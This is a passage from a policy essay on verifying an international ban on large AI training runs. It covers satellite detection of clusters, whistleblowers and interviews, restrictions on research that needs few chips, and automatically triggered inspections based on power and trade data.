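| 10²⁶ | Reporting and safety duties in California and New York | 290 days | Barely |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 8 years | Yes, if nobody can hide a larger site |

A treaty that relied on imagery to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would depend on no government keeping a secret training run going for ten months. That seems unsafe to rely on if a government expects a decisive advantage. A hidden site that takes ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would be too slow to matter at a limit of 10²⁷, but one with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁷ in ten months.

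Satellite imagery is better for checking limits on a cluster's speed than limits on a training run. Satellites begin to detect clusters reliably at about the cap in *A Narrow Path*, which is roughly the top speed of 10,000 H100s. The cap in *Keep the Future Human* is ten times as high, so a violation would be easier to see. Both proposals would also require licences for much slower clusters, equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s, which satellites would be little help in finding.

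Sites too small for satellites to detect will also be able to do more computation each year as chips become more efficient, because satellites reveal a site's cooling equipment but not how much computation its chips do. Scher and Thiergart report that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If this continued for five years, a site using 10 megawatts would be about ten times as fast and could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in nine months. This is one reason the MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient AI chips.

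The draft does not rely on satellites to enforce its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest, down to the draft's limit of sixteen, within two years. Each deadline is roughly the time a cluster of that size would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, given the draft's assumptions about chip speed. The largest clusters are the most urgent to register and the easiest to find. To find the small ones, authorities would depend on sales records, undercover purchases and informants.

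### Whistleblowers and interviews

Human sources depend less on the size of a building, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could use them within a year. A secret data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might reveal it.

An undeclared project is much more likely to be exposed if it involves many people. If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 200 staff has an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, while one with 20 staff has an 18 percent chance. The real chances are probably lower and not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff who would all fear the same punishment.

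The MIRI draft would require members to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Confidentiality agreements would not bind anyone who reported a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that whistleblowers could also be rewarded. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft is more cautious about rewards because a government may see them as bribing its citizens to betray it.

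Inspectors could also interview people who have not come forward. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing each of them twice a year would take about 200 interviews a week, which is manageable. Including everyone who attends the top AI conferences, about 70,000 people, would raise this to 2,800 a week. To protect researchers from misconduct by foreign interrogators, the draft would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview. But few people would reveal a secret government project in front of one of that government's officials.

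Lie detectors would not solve the problem of people lying in interviews, since scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening. A false answer may still be useful later if it contradicts a purchase record or another interview. The draft's monitoring of researchers' employment could also reveal patterns to inspectors, such as thirty specialists in the same field leaving their jobs within a few months and never publishing again.

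Human sources may become less useful as AI models take over more of the work. Scher points out that secret research currently needs both experts and computing power, but may eventually need only the computing power. A project that needs 200 people could then need only 20.

### Banning research that needs few chips

Researchers may be able to develop better training methods without the data centre needed to train a large model. According to Scher, about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could perform that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size worldwide.

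Such a laboratory could still undermine a treaty, because better training methods would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters. The MIRI draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or of evading the thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

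An international office would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must prohibit. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

Each government would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. China and the United States would conduct the interviews and place auditors inside organisations whose permitted work looked much like prohibited work. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including software on researchers' work computers and AI programs that read an organisation's code and report only suspected violations. These AI programs would expose fewer trade secrets than human auditors, but inspectors would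 need proof that the programs had read all the code and that nobody had manipulated them.

Scher's most useful suggestion is to look for the results of secret research in large training runs, which doesn't require finding the small laboratory that did the research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need many more chips to test or use what they have found. If all large clusters are under inspection, inspectors can check the code of every substantial training run for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This would not catch a government that also had a large secret data centre, but it would make research at a small one much less valuable.

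### Scientific freedom and whether a research ban could work

The MIRI draft calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Its main precedent is American law on nuclear weapons, under which information about their design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case.

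The nuclear rule covers a narrow subject that few people study. AI methods are much more widely used, and a technique that makes a general-purpose model cheaper to train may do the same for a model that reads X-rays. A university team could not always tell in advance whether its work would be allowed. The draft would let researchers ask for a ruling, which helps with clear questions, but a cautious team might abandon harmless work rather than wait for an answer or risk prosecution.

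A government agency that tracks scientists, reads their code and reviews their papers could also use these powers against its critics, and Scher lists political repression among the main risks. The draft argues that superintelligent AI would be worse for liberty, because whoever controlled it might have unrivalled power. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is both likely and close, because others will see a certain loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

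Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. The rest of the field continued, whereas the MIRI draft would stop the main line of work in AI, possibly for decades.

A research ban would slow progress in the open far more reliably than it would stop a determined government. Companies have shareholders and lawyers, and academics want to publish, so most of them would probably obey. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A secret state programme would be harder to stop because its researchers don't need to publish, and they work for the government that should punish them.

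### Inspections that data could trigger

Someone still has to act on a suspicion, and no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that such inspections tend not to happen when the suspected state has a powerful ally. They propose that an anomaly in data from power grids, chip exports or cloud computing companies should trigger an inspection automatically.

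The MIRI draft would require the host to open a suspected site within 24 hours, much faster than under the chemical treaty, but only after every member of the draft's Executive Council had agreed. China and the United States would be the founding members, so either could block an inspection of itself. An automatic trigger for inspections would remove that veto, so the two governments might refuse to accept one.

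The fear that inspectors will find nothing seems to have discouraged governments from requesting inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. Using a power reading to trigger inspections would help, because a clean result wouldn't embarrass any ambassador. Governments also wouldn't have to reveal a spy or a satellite's capabilities to justify a request.

Data would make a better trigger for inspections if they identified a specific building. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. The gap could justify an audit of importers, but it doesn't show where the servers are. An unexplained 10-megawatt electrical load would show inspectors which building to visit.

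Negotiators would also have to decide how sensitive the trigger should be, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites with large, steady loads, and the system wrongly flags 1 percent of them each month. That would mean 120 needless inspections a year, six times the number the MIRI draft allows in any one country. A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations. Each government would probably want the trigger to be more sensitive for its rival than for itself.

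Politics would still play a part even if inspections were automatic. The suspected state would supply much of the data, and could dispute a reading or stop sending data. If it refused to admit inspectors, other governments would still have to decide whether to accuse it, though they could point to a broken rule instead of a private suspicion. A laboratory with eight chips would not trigger an inspection automatically. Inspectors would learn of it only if somebody told them, and a person would have to judge whether the informant was telling the truth.
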